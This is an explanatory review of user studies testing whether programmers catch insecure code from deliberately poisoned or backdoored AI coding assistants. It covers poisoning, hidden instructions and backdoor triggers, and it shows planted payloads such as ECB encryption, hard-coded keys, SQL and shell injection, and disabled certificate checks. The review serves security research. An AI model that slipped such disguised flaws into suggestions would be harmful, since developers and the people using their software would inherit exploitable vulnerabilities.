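# Do Programmers Notice Poisoned AI Code Suggestions? The Controlled Experiments

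## What the experiments test and how they count a miss

Many programmers now write software with an AI assistant, a program that has learned from large collections of existing code and offers new code on request. Some of that code has security flaws because assistants make mistakes, but an attacker can also cause such flaws on purpose. A poisoned suggestion is code, or a command, that someone has deliberately made insecure or harmful and that an assistant offers to a programmer. The insecure or harmful part is called the payload. The programmer is often the last safeguard before the payload reaches a finished product. Several controlled experiments have tested how well this safeguard works by having programmers do ordinary tasks with an assistant that researchers have secretly tampered with, and counting who notices.

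The researchers act as the attacker by inserting a vulnerability, called a planted flaw, so they know what there is to find. Many label the flaw with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a program puts a visitor's input directly into a database command, so a hostile visitor can add commands of their own.

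### Assistants, agents and the people who supervise them

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, distinguish completion tools, which continue what the programmer has already typed, from generation tools, which turn a request in plain English into a block of code. A coding agent does more of the job. Given a goal, it edits files, runs commands and tests, and tries again when something fails. It may show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve a command before it runs, for some steps. Agents have spread quickly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers used them in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

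An attacker can plant insecure examples in the public code from which a model learns. They can also use hidden instructions, placed for instance in the settings of a user's account, to make an otherwise sound model write insecure code. Or they can leave the model alone and tamper with the channel between it and the programmer, so that the code the programmer pastes differs from the code on the screen. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes user tests of hidden instructions and of a tampered browser.

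Supervision has changed along with the tools. In August and September 2026 Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said that they watch the agent's output and step in when needed, and about half said that they carefully review most or all of the code. They were less careful with commands and other actions. Without close review, 64% often approved at least one type, such as reading secret files or contacting outside services, as did 61% of the careful code reviewers. These are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that the sample represents all developers, but usage data show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts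 bypassed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more prompts. Since August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. An experiment in which a person approves every command therefore tests a task that some developers now leave to software.

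### Why nobody tells the participants

A warning changes what people look for, as Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) showed in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, a study without AI. They had 20 computer science students write the registration and login code for a social network. Half of the students knew that the study was about storing passwords securely, and their task asked for it. The other half believed that it was about the usability of Java frameworks. Four of the ten informed students stored the passwords securely, and none of the ten uninformed students did. In an earlier pilot, some uninformed students went back to secure their code after they had finished the task and seen survey questions about password storage, which shows that they had the skill but had not thought to use it.

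Telling participants that the assistant might be poisoned would probably have the same effect. They would hunt for flaws, and the experiment would measure how well people search when they know there is something to find. Oh and colleagues therefore did not warn participants. Even learning about earlier mistakes can change behaviour mid-session. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered defective code. In one task of each set of three, the defect was silent, meaning that the code still passed the supplied checks. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first set and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 in the second. Practice may explain part of the rise, but one participant said that the results had made them suspect a trap.

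Researchers may not need to hide that a study is taking place. An earlier experiment hired freelancers for what looked like a normal job. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated it as an openly announced study and found that the deception had not had a large effect. Asking for security mattered much more. According to slides by Danilova and colleagues, 5 of 21 freelancers wrote secure code without such a request, and 15 of 22 did with one. This evidence comes from a single password task, and the researchers call for more studies. The result on deception still supports a common compromise, in which participants know they are being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic also used this approach in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

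Hiding a study's purpose is still deception, and ethics boards attach conditions to it. The US rule that exempts certain low-risk behavioural studies, as quoted by Oregon State University, covers a misleading study only if participants agree beforehand to be unaware of its purpose or misled about it. Brown University has its researchers tell participants during consent that some parts of the study will not be explained until the end. SACHRP, a government advisory committee, holds in *Attachment B* (2017) that this advance agreement respects a participant's autonomy. Even with that agreement, the University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* rules out deception about significant matters that would affect a person's willingness to take part.

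In a debriefing after the session, the researchers explain what they hid and why, and participants may get the chance to withdraw their data. The security study *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) told participants that their pay depended on performance, but paid everyone the same $50 and explained the deception in a form afterwards. A board can waive consent if asking for it in advance would reveal the deception. In the phishing experiment *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a company's staff knew nothing beforehand, received an explanation by email and had 60 days to opt out.

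*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) holds that deception is never justified if it would significantly harm bystanders. A poisoned assistant could harm strangers who used it, so Oh and colleagues ran the server for theirs only during the study. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers changed only the text of the prompt, and an approval triggered nothing dangerous.

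### Accepting, noticing, and submitting insecure code

Studies often conflate outcomes that can occur separately. Acceptance means the participant keeps the payload in the submitted work or approves the command, whether or not they noticed anything. Noticing means the participant identifies the problem, which can be shown by a report, a correction or an answer in a later interview. A broader count includes every insecure submission, even if the participant wrote the flaw themselves.

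Take an invented programmer, Mira, who is building a login page. Her assistant offers a database query with a planted SQL injection flaw. The session might end in any of these ways:

| What Mira does | Accepts the payload | Notices | Submits insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits the query unchanged and suspects nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sees the flaw, runs out of time and leaves it in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
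| Repairs the query, then stores passwords as plain text out of habit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swaps the query for a safe one from a tutorial because it is shorter | No | No | No |

The last row is misleading because anyone who looks only at the finished code will think Mira was vigilant. Something similar happened in the user study of *Beware EviLLM*. One participant submitted clean code after an unexpected paste, but thought the pasted text was left over from the previous participant and didn't identify the payload. Another also missed the payload, and submitted vulnerable code even after remarking that the ChatGPT site lacked a secure connection.

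Dissanayake and colleagues tracked whether participants checked the code, found evidence of a defect, recognised it and fixed it. The defects were ordinary programming errors, such as a billing function that ignored refunds, but the method also applies to security. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of 71 tasks with a silent defect. A check aimed at the requirements produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those, but left it unfixed in 4 of the 30. A score based only on the final code would not distinguish those 4 from tasks where participants noticed nothing. Confidence ratings are not a substitute for measuring noticing either, since participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived.

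Whether code counts as insecure also depends on how it is assessed. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) compares manual review with static analysis, in which a program scans code for known bad patterns without running it. Manual review takes a lot of labour and needs checks for reliability, while static analysis misses context. Egli and Balebako run the code first and judge its security only if it works. Under this rule, the count of secure solutions from informed students in the study by Naiakshina and colleagues would change from four in ten to three in eight, because one secure solution and one insecure one did not function.

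One explanation for why programmers accept poisoned suggestions is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Keeping a poisoned query is an error of commission. If Mira asks the assistant to review her page and hands it in with plain-text passwords because the review did not mention them, she makes an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when the correction took extra work or when they held more favourable attitudes to AI.

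Accepting vulnerable code does not by itself prove the bias, though. One example of overreliance in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) is a programmer who accepts vulnerable code in deference to the system, despite having the information or expertise to act differently. Someone who has never heard of SQL injection lacks that expertise and might write the same flaw unaided.

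### Two kinds of control group

Researchers need a control group to find out how much insecure code people would have written anyway. This group does the same task without the poisoned tool, and the measured effect depends on what it uses instead. Suppose 20 people use a poisoned assistant, 20 use a clean version of it, and 20 use no assistant, and that 16, 11 and 8 of them, respectively, submit insecure code. The gap between the poisoned assistant and no assistant is 40 percentage points, which might matter to a company deciding whether to allow assistants at all. But the poison accounts for only 25 of those points, the gap between the poisoned and clean versions, and the assistant itself accounts for the other 15.

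A clean tool is one that nobody has tampered with, but it can still write vulnerable code. Oh and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant, were vulnerable without any attack. In their own experiment, ten of the thirty developers worked without an assistant as a control group. The literature review *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants used both a poisoned and a clean model, which comes closer to isolating the attack's effect. All 21 participants in *Beware EviLLM* used the tampered tool, so the result shows how many submitted vulnerable code but not how many would have done so without the tampering.

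### Misses, false alarms and rare threats

The miss rate is the share of planted flaws or dangerous commands that participants let through. A participant could get a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything, so experiments also need to measure false alarms, which are harmless suggestions or commands that a participant rejects as dangerous. Threat frequency is the share of items shown to a participant that are dangerous.

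If a participant answers 200 permission prompts and 4 of them are dangerous, the threat frequency is 4/200, or 2%. Suppose she approves 3 of the 4 dangerous commands, so her miss rate is 75%. She also mistakes 6 of the 196 harmless commands for dangerous ones and refuses them, so her false-alarm rate is about 3%. A colleague who approves all 200 without reading them makes the right decision 98% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%.

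When dangers are this rare, the overall approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully people review. A flawless reviewer would approve 98% of these prompts, so either careful or careless reviewers could produce the 97% that Anthropic reports. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In many experiments, by contrast, every task hides a flaw, so the threat frequency is 100% and participants have no chance to raise a false alarm. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks with correct code for comparison, but four of each participant's six tasks still had a defect, far more than one would expect in a normal working day.

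### Reading small counts

Some of the groups in these experiments have only eight or ten members, and a percentage from so few people can mislead. Suppose that 9 of 12 participants accept a payload. The observed rate is 75%, but another dozen programmers from the same population might easily have produced 7 or 11. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. The exact version, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes straight from the probabilities of the possible counts. Its lower end is the true rate *p* at which 9 or more acceptances would turn up in just 2.5% of such experiments:

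P(9 or more of 12) = 220*p*⁹(1−*p*)³ + 66*p*¹⁰(1−*p*)² + 12*p*¹¹(1−*p*) + *p*¹² = 0.025

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.43. The upper end of the interval is about 0.95, the rate at which 9 or fewer acceptances would occur in 2.5% of experiments. The count is therefore consistent with a population in which fewer than half accept the payload, and also with one in which nearly everybody does. If 90 of 120 people accepted it, the observed rate would again be 75%, but the interval would shrink to 66–82%. If all 12 of 12 accepted it, the interval would still run from 74% to 100%.

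Comparisons between small groups are even less reliable. Suppose 9 of 12 people accept the payload in one group and 6 of 12 in another. If the groups did not really differ, random assignment of these 24 people would still produce a gap of at least 25 percentage points about 40% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the counted items are independent, but tasks done by the same person are not. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people. The researchers therefore based their main test on participants instead of tasks. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and they call it suggestive.

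## A poisoned assistant in the editor, tested on thirty professional developers

In May 2024 Oh and colleagues presented *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They built a poisoned assistant into a working code editor and asked professional developers to complete three short programming tasks. Developers who could request whole blocks of code from the assistant usually kept the insecure code it suggested. On one task, though, developers without any assistant wrote insecure code just as often.

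### The developers and their tools

The thirty developers had programmed for ten years on average and came from three software companies, which had more than 30,000, about 400, and 60 employees. Oh and colleagues divided them into three groups of ten. One group had a poisoned completion tool, another had a poisoned generation tool, and the control group had no assistant. All participants could search the web.

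Both tools ran on CodeGen, an openly available model with 6.1 billion parameters. It did about as well as Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on a standard programming test. The researchers had altered CodeGen to offer insecure code for the three tasks and ordinary code for other requests.

In each group, four people worked mainly in cybersecurity and the other six mostly built tools for analysing compiled programs. Oh and colleagues class those six as non-specialists, although they acknowledge that this work is indirectly connected to security.

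The researchers asked participants to imagine they were developing an application that stores social security numbers, looks up records in a database and translates internet domain names into addresses. Participants received the tasks in random order, each with partly written code, and were paid $12 at the end. In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed the vulnerability in the suggested code. The paper quotes individual answers but doesn't report how many people noticed, so its figures measure acceptance and insecure submissions. It labels each person by group and number: C8 is the eighth developer with the completion tool, G7 the seventh with the generation tool, and N6 the sixth with no tool.

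### Three tasks and their planted flaws

The encryption task was to protect social security numbers with AES, a standard cipher, using the Python library PyCryptodome. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time with a secret key, and a "mode of operation" determines how it handles a series of these blocks. The assistant suggested electronic codebook (ECB) mode, which encrypts each block separately and adds nothing random. The US standards agency NIST points out in its *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A* that anyone who compares two blocks encrypted this way can tell whether the originals were equal. A social security number fits into one block, so if two records contained the same number, its encrypted form would be identical in both. An intruder who could get the application to encrypt numbers of their choice, perhaps by opening accounts, could also check guesses against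 a stolen copy of the database. PyCryptodome's *Classic modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* explicitly warns against ECB.

The suggestion had another weakness, a constant key. The key looked random but was a fixed string in the program itself, so anyone who obtained the code could decrypt every record, whatever the mode. Oh and colleagues file the task under CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. A secure solution generates the key from a source of randomness designed for cryptography and stores it outside the code. It also uses a mode such as GCM, which randomises the result and exposes tampering:

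```
key = get_random_bytes(16)
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)
```

In the database task, participants wrote a function that retrieves all students with a given major. The assistant suggested joining the user's input to the command:

```
"SELECT * FROM STUDENTS WHERE MAJOR='" + major + "'"
```

This allows SQL injection, because a quotation mark in the input ends the value and the database reads whatever follows as part of the command. A secure version sends the command and the value separately, so the database never interprets the value as an instruction:

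```
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM STUDENTS WHERE MAJOR = %s", (major,))
```

The remaining task was to find the address of a domain by running `nslookup`, a standard command-line program, from Python. The assistant's code joined the domain name to the command and set the option `shell=True`. According to the documentation page Python's *subprocess*, this option runs the command through the shell, the program that interprets commands typed into a terminal. In many shells a semicolon ends one command and starts another, so a hostile "domain name" could smuggle in a command of its own. The catalogue lists this as CWE-78, OS command injection. An older edition of Python's documentation, which Chromium keeps in its code archive, gives a similar example and strongly discourages the option when a command includes outside input. The secure alternative avoids the shell and passes the domain as a separate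 item:

```
subprocess.check_output(["nslookup", domain])
```

Python doesn't use the shell unless the programmer asks for it. A developer who has never heard of command injection can therefore write secure code here by leaving the option out.

### How often the code was insecure

The encryption task has two possible flaws, so each participant could produce four insecure outcomes. The table's "payload" columns count only insecure code that participants took from the assistant. Participants wrote the other insecure code themselves or copied it from elsewhere. Percentages are out of ten people per group, except for encryption in the control group, where they are out of nine because N6's code did not work.

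| Flaw | Generation tool: insecure | Generation tool: payload | Completion tool: insecure | Completion tool: payload | No tool: insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant key | 100% | 90% | 80% | 40% | 44% |
| ECB mode | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 90% | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Shell command injection | 70% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The generation tool had the biggest effect on the choice of encryption mode. Eight of the ten developers who used it submitted code that used ECB, compared with one of nine in the control group, a gap of 69 percentage points. The gap was 56 points for the constant key and 50 for the shell command.

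For SQL injection, there was no gap between the generation tool group and the control group. Nine developers accepted the tool's payload, and nine of the ten in the control group wrote a vulnerable query without any help. The SQL payload was one of the two most often accepted, but it did not increase the number of insecure programs, because most of these developers would probably have made a similar mistake anyway.

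With only ten developers per group, differences can arise by chance. If the generation tool had made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap as large as the one in encryption mode about 0.5% of the time. The figure is about 1% for the constant key and about 7% for the shell command, so the evidence for the shell command is weaker.

Oh and colleagues report more impressive statistics from chi-squared tests, which check whether proportions differ by more than chance would explain. They obtain χ² = 15.5 for insecure code across the three groups and χ² = 20.5 for accepted payloads across the two tools. Both values match a calculation that pools all four outcomes within each group, which gives insecure totals of 34 of 40 with the generation tool, 24 of 40 with the completion tool and 16 of 38 without a tool. Pooling treats these 118 outcomes as independent, although they come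 from only thirty people. Seven developers in the generation group accepted all four payloads, accounting for 28 of the group's 33 acceptances.

Counting each person once still supports the main finding. Developers accepted an average of 3.3 of 4 payloads from the generation tool and 1.3 from the completion tool. Randomly splitting these twenty people into two groups would produce a gap that large about 0.3% of the time. The generation group also had more insecure outcomes per person than the control group (3.4 against 1.8, leaving out N6), and chance would produce a gap that large about 0.6% of the time.

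The evidence against the completion tool is much weaker. Its users averaged 2.4 insecure outcomes, and chance alone would put them at least that far from the control group about a quarter of the time. In their conference slides for *ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024) conclude that developers with AI assistants were more likely to write insecure code in the encryption and domain tasks. That conclusion leaves out the SQL task, but even without it, chance would produce a gap like the one between the completion tool and no tool about 12% of the time.

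The results also depend on what the researchers accepted as secure. They counted two older encryption modes, CBC and CTR, as secure. These modes conceal which blocks of the original text are identical but do not detect tampering. NIST warns that an attacker can alter data encrypted in these modes to change the decrypted text predictably. The slides separate them from EAX and CCM, which detect tampering. If only EAX and CCM counted as secure, the insecure share would stay at 80% with the generation tool but rise from 30% to 70% with the completion tool and from 11% to 33% without a tool.

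G7's code for the domain task was counted as secure but probably should not have been. It kept `shell=True` and added a filter that rejected only the vertical bar and the percent sign, so a semicolon still gets through. Counting this code as insecure would raise the generation group's figure for the shell command from 70% to 80%.

### The effect of the poison and the effect of the tool

No group used an unpoisoned assistant, so the 69-point gap in encryption mode combines the effect of the poisoning with the effect of having a code generator at all. An unpoisoned CodeGen might also have suggested ECB to some participants, since it learned from public code that contains such mistakes.

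The payload columns show where the insecure code came from, but they do not solve this problem because they do not show what the same person would have submitted after a clean suggestion. The SQL task shows how much the two can differ.

The control group's success with encryption also depended heavily on what its members found online. Only five people in the group submitted a secure key, and four of them had used the same web page, which had an example with a random key and the secure EAX mode. Two people besides these four chose EAX and said that the official documentation recommended it. In the domain task, eight of the ten wrote secure code because they used Python's function without thinking about the shell option. These developers had good examples and a safe default, and might not have recognised an insecure suggestion.

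CodeGen is weak by 2026 standards, and its suggestions were short enough to read quickly. Current coding agents give a reviewer far more to check per request. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to what people would accept from an agent. Developers' mistake of checking that code works but not that it is secure could more easily carry over to agents.

### How payloads got into the code

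The generation tool was most useful at the start of a task, when developers had little or no code on the screen. Most people in that group used it instead of searching the web. They typed a brief request, such as one for AES encryption, skimmed the answer and kept it with few changes. In the interviews, they said they had mainly inspected the logic. Four of them (G1, G3, G8 and G9) were not confident that they understood their code. They pasted the suggestion, checked that the output met the requirements and submitted it. Insecure code easily passes that check, because ECB still encrypts the number and a vulnerable query still returns the right students.

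Most developers with the completion tool began with a web search. Five pasted complete code from a web page, so the tool offered no suggestions for it. Three others read an example and typed it out. They saw suggestions but often ignored them because they already knew what they wanted to write.

This habit gave only partial protection. Of those eight developers, C3, C4 and C5 accepted no payload, but each submitted a constant key that had not come from the assistant. The habit also makes the tools harder to compare. Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many planted flaws people saw, and Oh and colleagues do not report how many payloads appeared on the completion group's screens. That group's lower acceptance rate may be partly due to seeing the payload less often, rather than to better judgement.

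The completion tool was more dangerous when a developer was fixing an error. C8, a security specialist, had chosen CBC, a mode the researchers count as secure, for the encryption task. While he was fixing an unrelated error to get the program to run, the tool suggested the insecure ECB mode, and he accepted it without question. When he then got an error about the key length, he also accepted the tool's constant key. "I wasn't up for figuring out the key length," he said afterwards, and he had trusted the tool to supply a key that fitted.

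Several participants blamed a lack of time. C8 said he was too rushed to make sure the code was secure, and most of the specialists said they had concentrated on getting the program to work because development time was limited. G7 gave up on a random key partly for the same reason. These explanations are plausible, but Oh and colleagues did not vary the time available, so we can't tell whether more time would have helped. Participants also gave them after the interviewer had brought up security, when lack of time was a convenient excuse. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have taken less care than they would at work, because the tasks had no connection to their real jobs.

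### Three developers who resisted

Only three people in the generation group avoided any of the payloads, and none of them got through all three tasks securely.

G7, a security specialist, came closest to being a vigilant reviewer. G7 repeatedly asked the assistant for more secure code and fixed the SQL query by sending the user's input separately. For the encryption key, G7 tried to hash the current time, a poor source of randomness because an attacker can guess it. After running into errors and with little time left, G7 went back to the constant key and also kept ECB. G7 evidently knew that a constant key was a problem and submitted it anyway.

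G6, who was not a specialist, replaced ECB with the secure CCM mode but kept the constant key. She also accepted the vulnerable query. That experience led her not to use the assistant for the domain task, because she felt that turning to it first would stop her from considering other solutions. Her code for that task was secure, but she had no chance to notice the payload.

G10, another specialist, declined the suggestions for two tasks and accepted the vulnerable query. He wrote his own encryption code with the secure EAX mode and, once again, a constant key. He declined mainly because he was unsure whether the tool was reliable, not because of security, and said he would have been happy to use its code if he had known that it worked. He might therefore have accepted the payloads from a more reliable assistant, which is worrying now that assistants make fewer obvious errors.

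Oh and colleagues infer from these three cases that developers review suggestions more carefully if they understand common vulnerabilities and know that an assistant can offer insecure code. This inference fits G7 better than the other two. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, giving freelance developers a password task and an assistant manipulated to suggest MD5, an outdated method unsuitable for storing passwords. Security prompts, warnings and official guidelines raised awareness, but 32% of the participants who had received a notice about insecure AI recommendations still accepted the weak code, mistakenly believing it was secure.

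### Specialists and long-serving developers

Specialists were no better overall. Adding up the four outcomes for each person gives the following counts of insecure results:

| | Security specialists | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Generation tool | 12 of 16 | 22 of 24 |
| Completion tool | 13 of 16 | 11 of 24 |
| No tool | 9 of 16 | 7 of 22 |

Specialists did somewhat better than non-specialists with the generation tool and much worse with the completion tool. Their advantage with the generation tool came entirely from G7 and G10, as the other two specialists accepted every payload. None of the eight specialists who had an assistant submitted a secure encryption key, compared with two of the twelve non-specialists. Three of the four specialists with the completion tool used ECB, while all six non-specialists in that group avoided it.

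The interviews help explain this. Most specialists knew about the security issues when the researchers asked, and some had sensed that the study was about security. Yet most were unfamiliar with secure cryptographic practice and had concentrated on making the program work. The non-specialists who wrote secure code also knew little about secure coding. They had followed examples from the web that happened to be secure.

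Each row of the table contains only four specialists, so one person can change its result considerably. Their expertise also varied, and someone who analyses malware, for example, may seldom choose an encryption mode. Oh and colleagues advise caution about this part of the analysis. In this sample, a security job did not reliably protect people from these payloads. The sample is too small to show that relevant knowledge makes no difference, and G7's repaired query suggests that such knowledge sometimes helps.

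Oh and colleagues also compare developers with at least four years of experience to those with less, and say that the less experienced appeared to write more secure code. Some of the percentages behind this comparison do not match the counts beside them:

- For the encryption key, the paper has four of thirteen less experienced developers using a secure one and gives the share as 69.23%. Four of thirteen is 30.77%. The printed figure is the share whose key was insecure.
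- For the encryption mode, the same 69.23% stands beside four of thirteen who used an insecure one. Here it is the share whose mode was secure.
- In the domain task, the paper has seven of sixteen more experienced developers failing and gives 41.18%, which is seven of seventeen. Together with six failures among the less experienced, that makes thirteen, but the paper's table of individual results has fourteen.

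The SQL results are also inconsistent. The table lists N6 as having the only secure query in the control group, but one passage lists N2 instead, who reportedly secured the code by accident while removing errors. The comparison by experience lists both N6 and N3.

The corrected figures leave little of the apparent advantage. Secure keys came from 4 of 13 less experienced developers (31%) and 3 of 16 more experienced ones (19%). For encryption mode, 69% of the less experienced group and 50% of the more experienced group had secure code. The paper reports two people with secure SQL queries in each group, and failure rates in the domain task were close. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between years of experience and accepted payloads in any task. But only twenty people had a poisoned tool, and in a sample that small a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant,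 so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

The meaning of "experience" is also unclear. If thirteen of the thirty developers had programmed for less than four years, an average of ten years would require a wider spread than the paper reports. The two passages may refer to different kinds of experience, such as all programming versus professional work.

In a larger experiment with an unpoisoned assistant, however, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) found that programming experience significantly improved the security of code from 159 developers (*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*). Experience may help people write secure code without helping them catch a payload, but thirty developers are too few to establish that difference.

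### What developers said about trust

Before the experiment, Oh and colleagues ran an online survey of 238 people, nearly 90% of whom described themselves as students, although most had done some paid programming. Respondents had to identify the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code, one with badly managed keys and one with faulty AES encryption. About 41% found the key problem and 18.5% found the encryption problem, but only 8.4% found both. Unlike the developers in the experiment, the respondents knew there was a flaw to find.

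More than four fifths of respondents reported some security experience, and those who did trusted code from AI tools more than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that they felt able to spot and fix any problems. Reported experience correlated only weakly with quiz scores (0.18), which gives limited support for that confidence. When respondents explained why they trusted or distrusted the tools, they mostly talked about whether the code worked and rarely mentioned security. Only three gave security concerns as a reason for distrust. Of those who replied to a later email, 91.9% said they were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

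About 51% of survey respondents said they always or often trusted suggestions from a completion tool, compared with 12% for a generation tool. In the experiment, however, developers accepted many more payloads from the generation tool. The survey and the experiment involved different people, so the contrast does not prove that anyone acted against their stated views. It does suggest that general trust in a type of tool poorly predicts whether developers will accept its payloads, and that it may matter more whether the tool supplies the first draft.

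Participants' confidence in their own code was also a poor guide to its security. After the experiment, they said they understood their code for the SQL task better than their code for the other two, because most of them used SQL regularly at work, but 26 of the 30 had submitted a vulnerable query.

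## Disguised flaws from a backdoored model, tested on ten programmers

Oh and colleagues did not disguise the flaws they planted, so a developer who read the code and knew the weakness could spot them. An attacker may hide flaws better. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, tested a backdoored model, which writes normal code until its input contains a certain cue and then suggests flawed code, called a payload. They had rewritten the payloads to look like ordinary code. All ten programmers who used the model in a lab left the payloads in their programs. But nobody saw the same flaws undisguised, so we can't tell from this study whether the disguise made any difference.

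### One poisoned task and one clean task

Participants worked in the code editor Visual Studio Code. They typed a request in plain English, and the researchers' extension returned code that they could accept, edit or ignore. They could search the web but not use another AI assistant. The researchers observed participants with their consent but did not tell them the study's main purpose or that one of the models would write insecure code. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed participants about their programming practices, especially security.

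Everyone began with the backdoored model. The task was to complete a small web application that fetches a list of product categories from an outside service and displays it on the homepage. It had two payloads:

- The template payload built the page in a way that allows cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which text from outside can run as a program in a visitor's browser. Flask, the web framework for the task, has a safer function for this, `render_template`.
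- The connection payload turned off the check that the outside service is genuine (CWE-295), so someone who controls the network could impersonate the service and send false data. Python's Requests library makes this check by default, so a programmer who had never heard of the problem would normally get it right.

Participants then used a clean model to complete a simple chat server, a task with no payload. They had to set the server's address and port and make it wait for incoming connections.

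Each participant used both models, so a generally cautious person would be cautious with both. But the poisoned task always came first, and the two tasks were different. If participants had treated the two models' suggestions differently, the cause could have been the model, the task or practice with the extension. Yan and colleagues could have separated these by randomising the order and pairing each model with each task for half of the participants.

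### What the participants kept

The ten participants had between two and eleven years of programming experience, averaging 5.7. All knew Python and had used AI coding assistants. According to the demographic table in the full version by Yan and colleagues, only five had ever worked as paid programmers, and four mainly did web programming. Six had security experience, meaning a master's or doctoral background in security or work on secure applications. The researchers labelled the other four "non-security", although they had taken cybersecurity courses.

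In the table, "edited" means that the participant made minor changes to the suggestion. In the two payload columns, the payload survived every edit.

| Participant | Security experience | Template payload | Connection payload | Clean code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | No | Unchanged | Edited | Unchanged |
| P2 | No | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| P3 | No | Unchanged | Edited | Edited |
| P4 | No | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
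| P5 | Yes | Edited | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| P6 | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Edited |
| P7 | Yes | Edited | Unchanged | Edited |
| P8 | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| P9 | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| P10 | Yes | Edited | Edited | Edited |

Nine of the ten programmers accepted at least one of the two payloads unchanged. The tenth, P10, edited both suggestions but left both payloads in. The nine-in-ten figure understates the problem, because all ten submitted work that contained both payloads.

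Editing the suggested code is weak evidence that a participant was watching for security flaws. In the paper's screenshot of the extension, the suggested code fetches data from a different web address than the one in the task, so a participant might have had to change it just to make the program work. P10 changed the code out of general dissatisfaction with how well AI-written code works, and mainly wanted to get the program working. One of the developers who resisted payloads in the experiment by Oh and colleagues also distrusted the tool's reliability more than its security.

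The exact 95% interval is about 56% to 99.7% for nine out of ten, and it starts at about 69% for ten out of ten. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a population in which most programmers would remove at least one of these payloads, but it is compatible with one in which almost nobody would, or three in ten would. These intervals account only for chance in who took part, not for any differences between a company's web developers and people who had mostly studied security or had never worked as paid programmers.

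### What the clean model adds

With clean suggestions included, researchers can count false alarms as well as misses. If people keep clean and poisoned code at the same rate, they are not telling the two apart.

Participants kept all twenty payloads and used the clean code in all ten chat servers. They left 14 of 20 poisoned suggestions (70%) and 6 of 10 clean ones (60%) unchanged, so their edits do not suggest that they were more suspicious of the poisoned code.

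Yan and colleagues ran a chi-squared test and found no significant difference in acceptance between the backdoored and clean models (χ² = 0.27). They compared eight acceptances out of ten for the backdoored model with seven out of ten for the clean one, but their table shows nine participants accepting at least one poisoned suggestion unchanged and six accepting the clean code unchanged. The comparison is also uneven because the poisoned task gave each person two chances to accept something unchanged, while the clean task gave only one. The test also treats the twenty results as if they came from twenty people, although they came from ten.

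A test suited to this design uses only the participants who responded differently to the two models. By the table's counts, there were three (P3, P6 and P7), and all of them accepted a poisoned suggestion unchanged but edited the clean one. If the model made no difference, three such participants would all differ in the same direction a quarter of the time. A result below the usual 5% threshold would have required at least six of the ten participants to respond differently, all in the same direction. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that people treated the two models alike. The twenty surviving payloads are better evidence that they did not recognise the danger or did not act on it.

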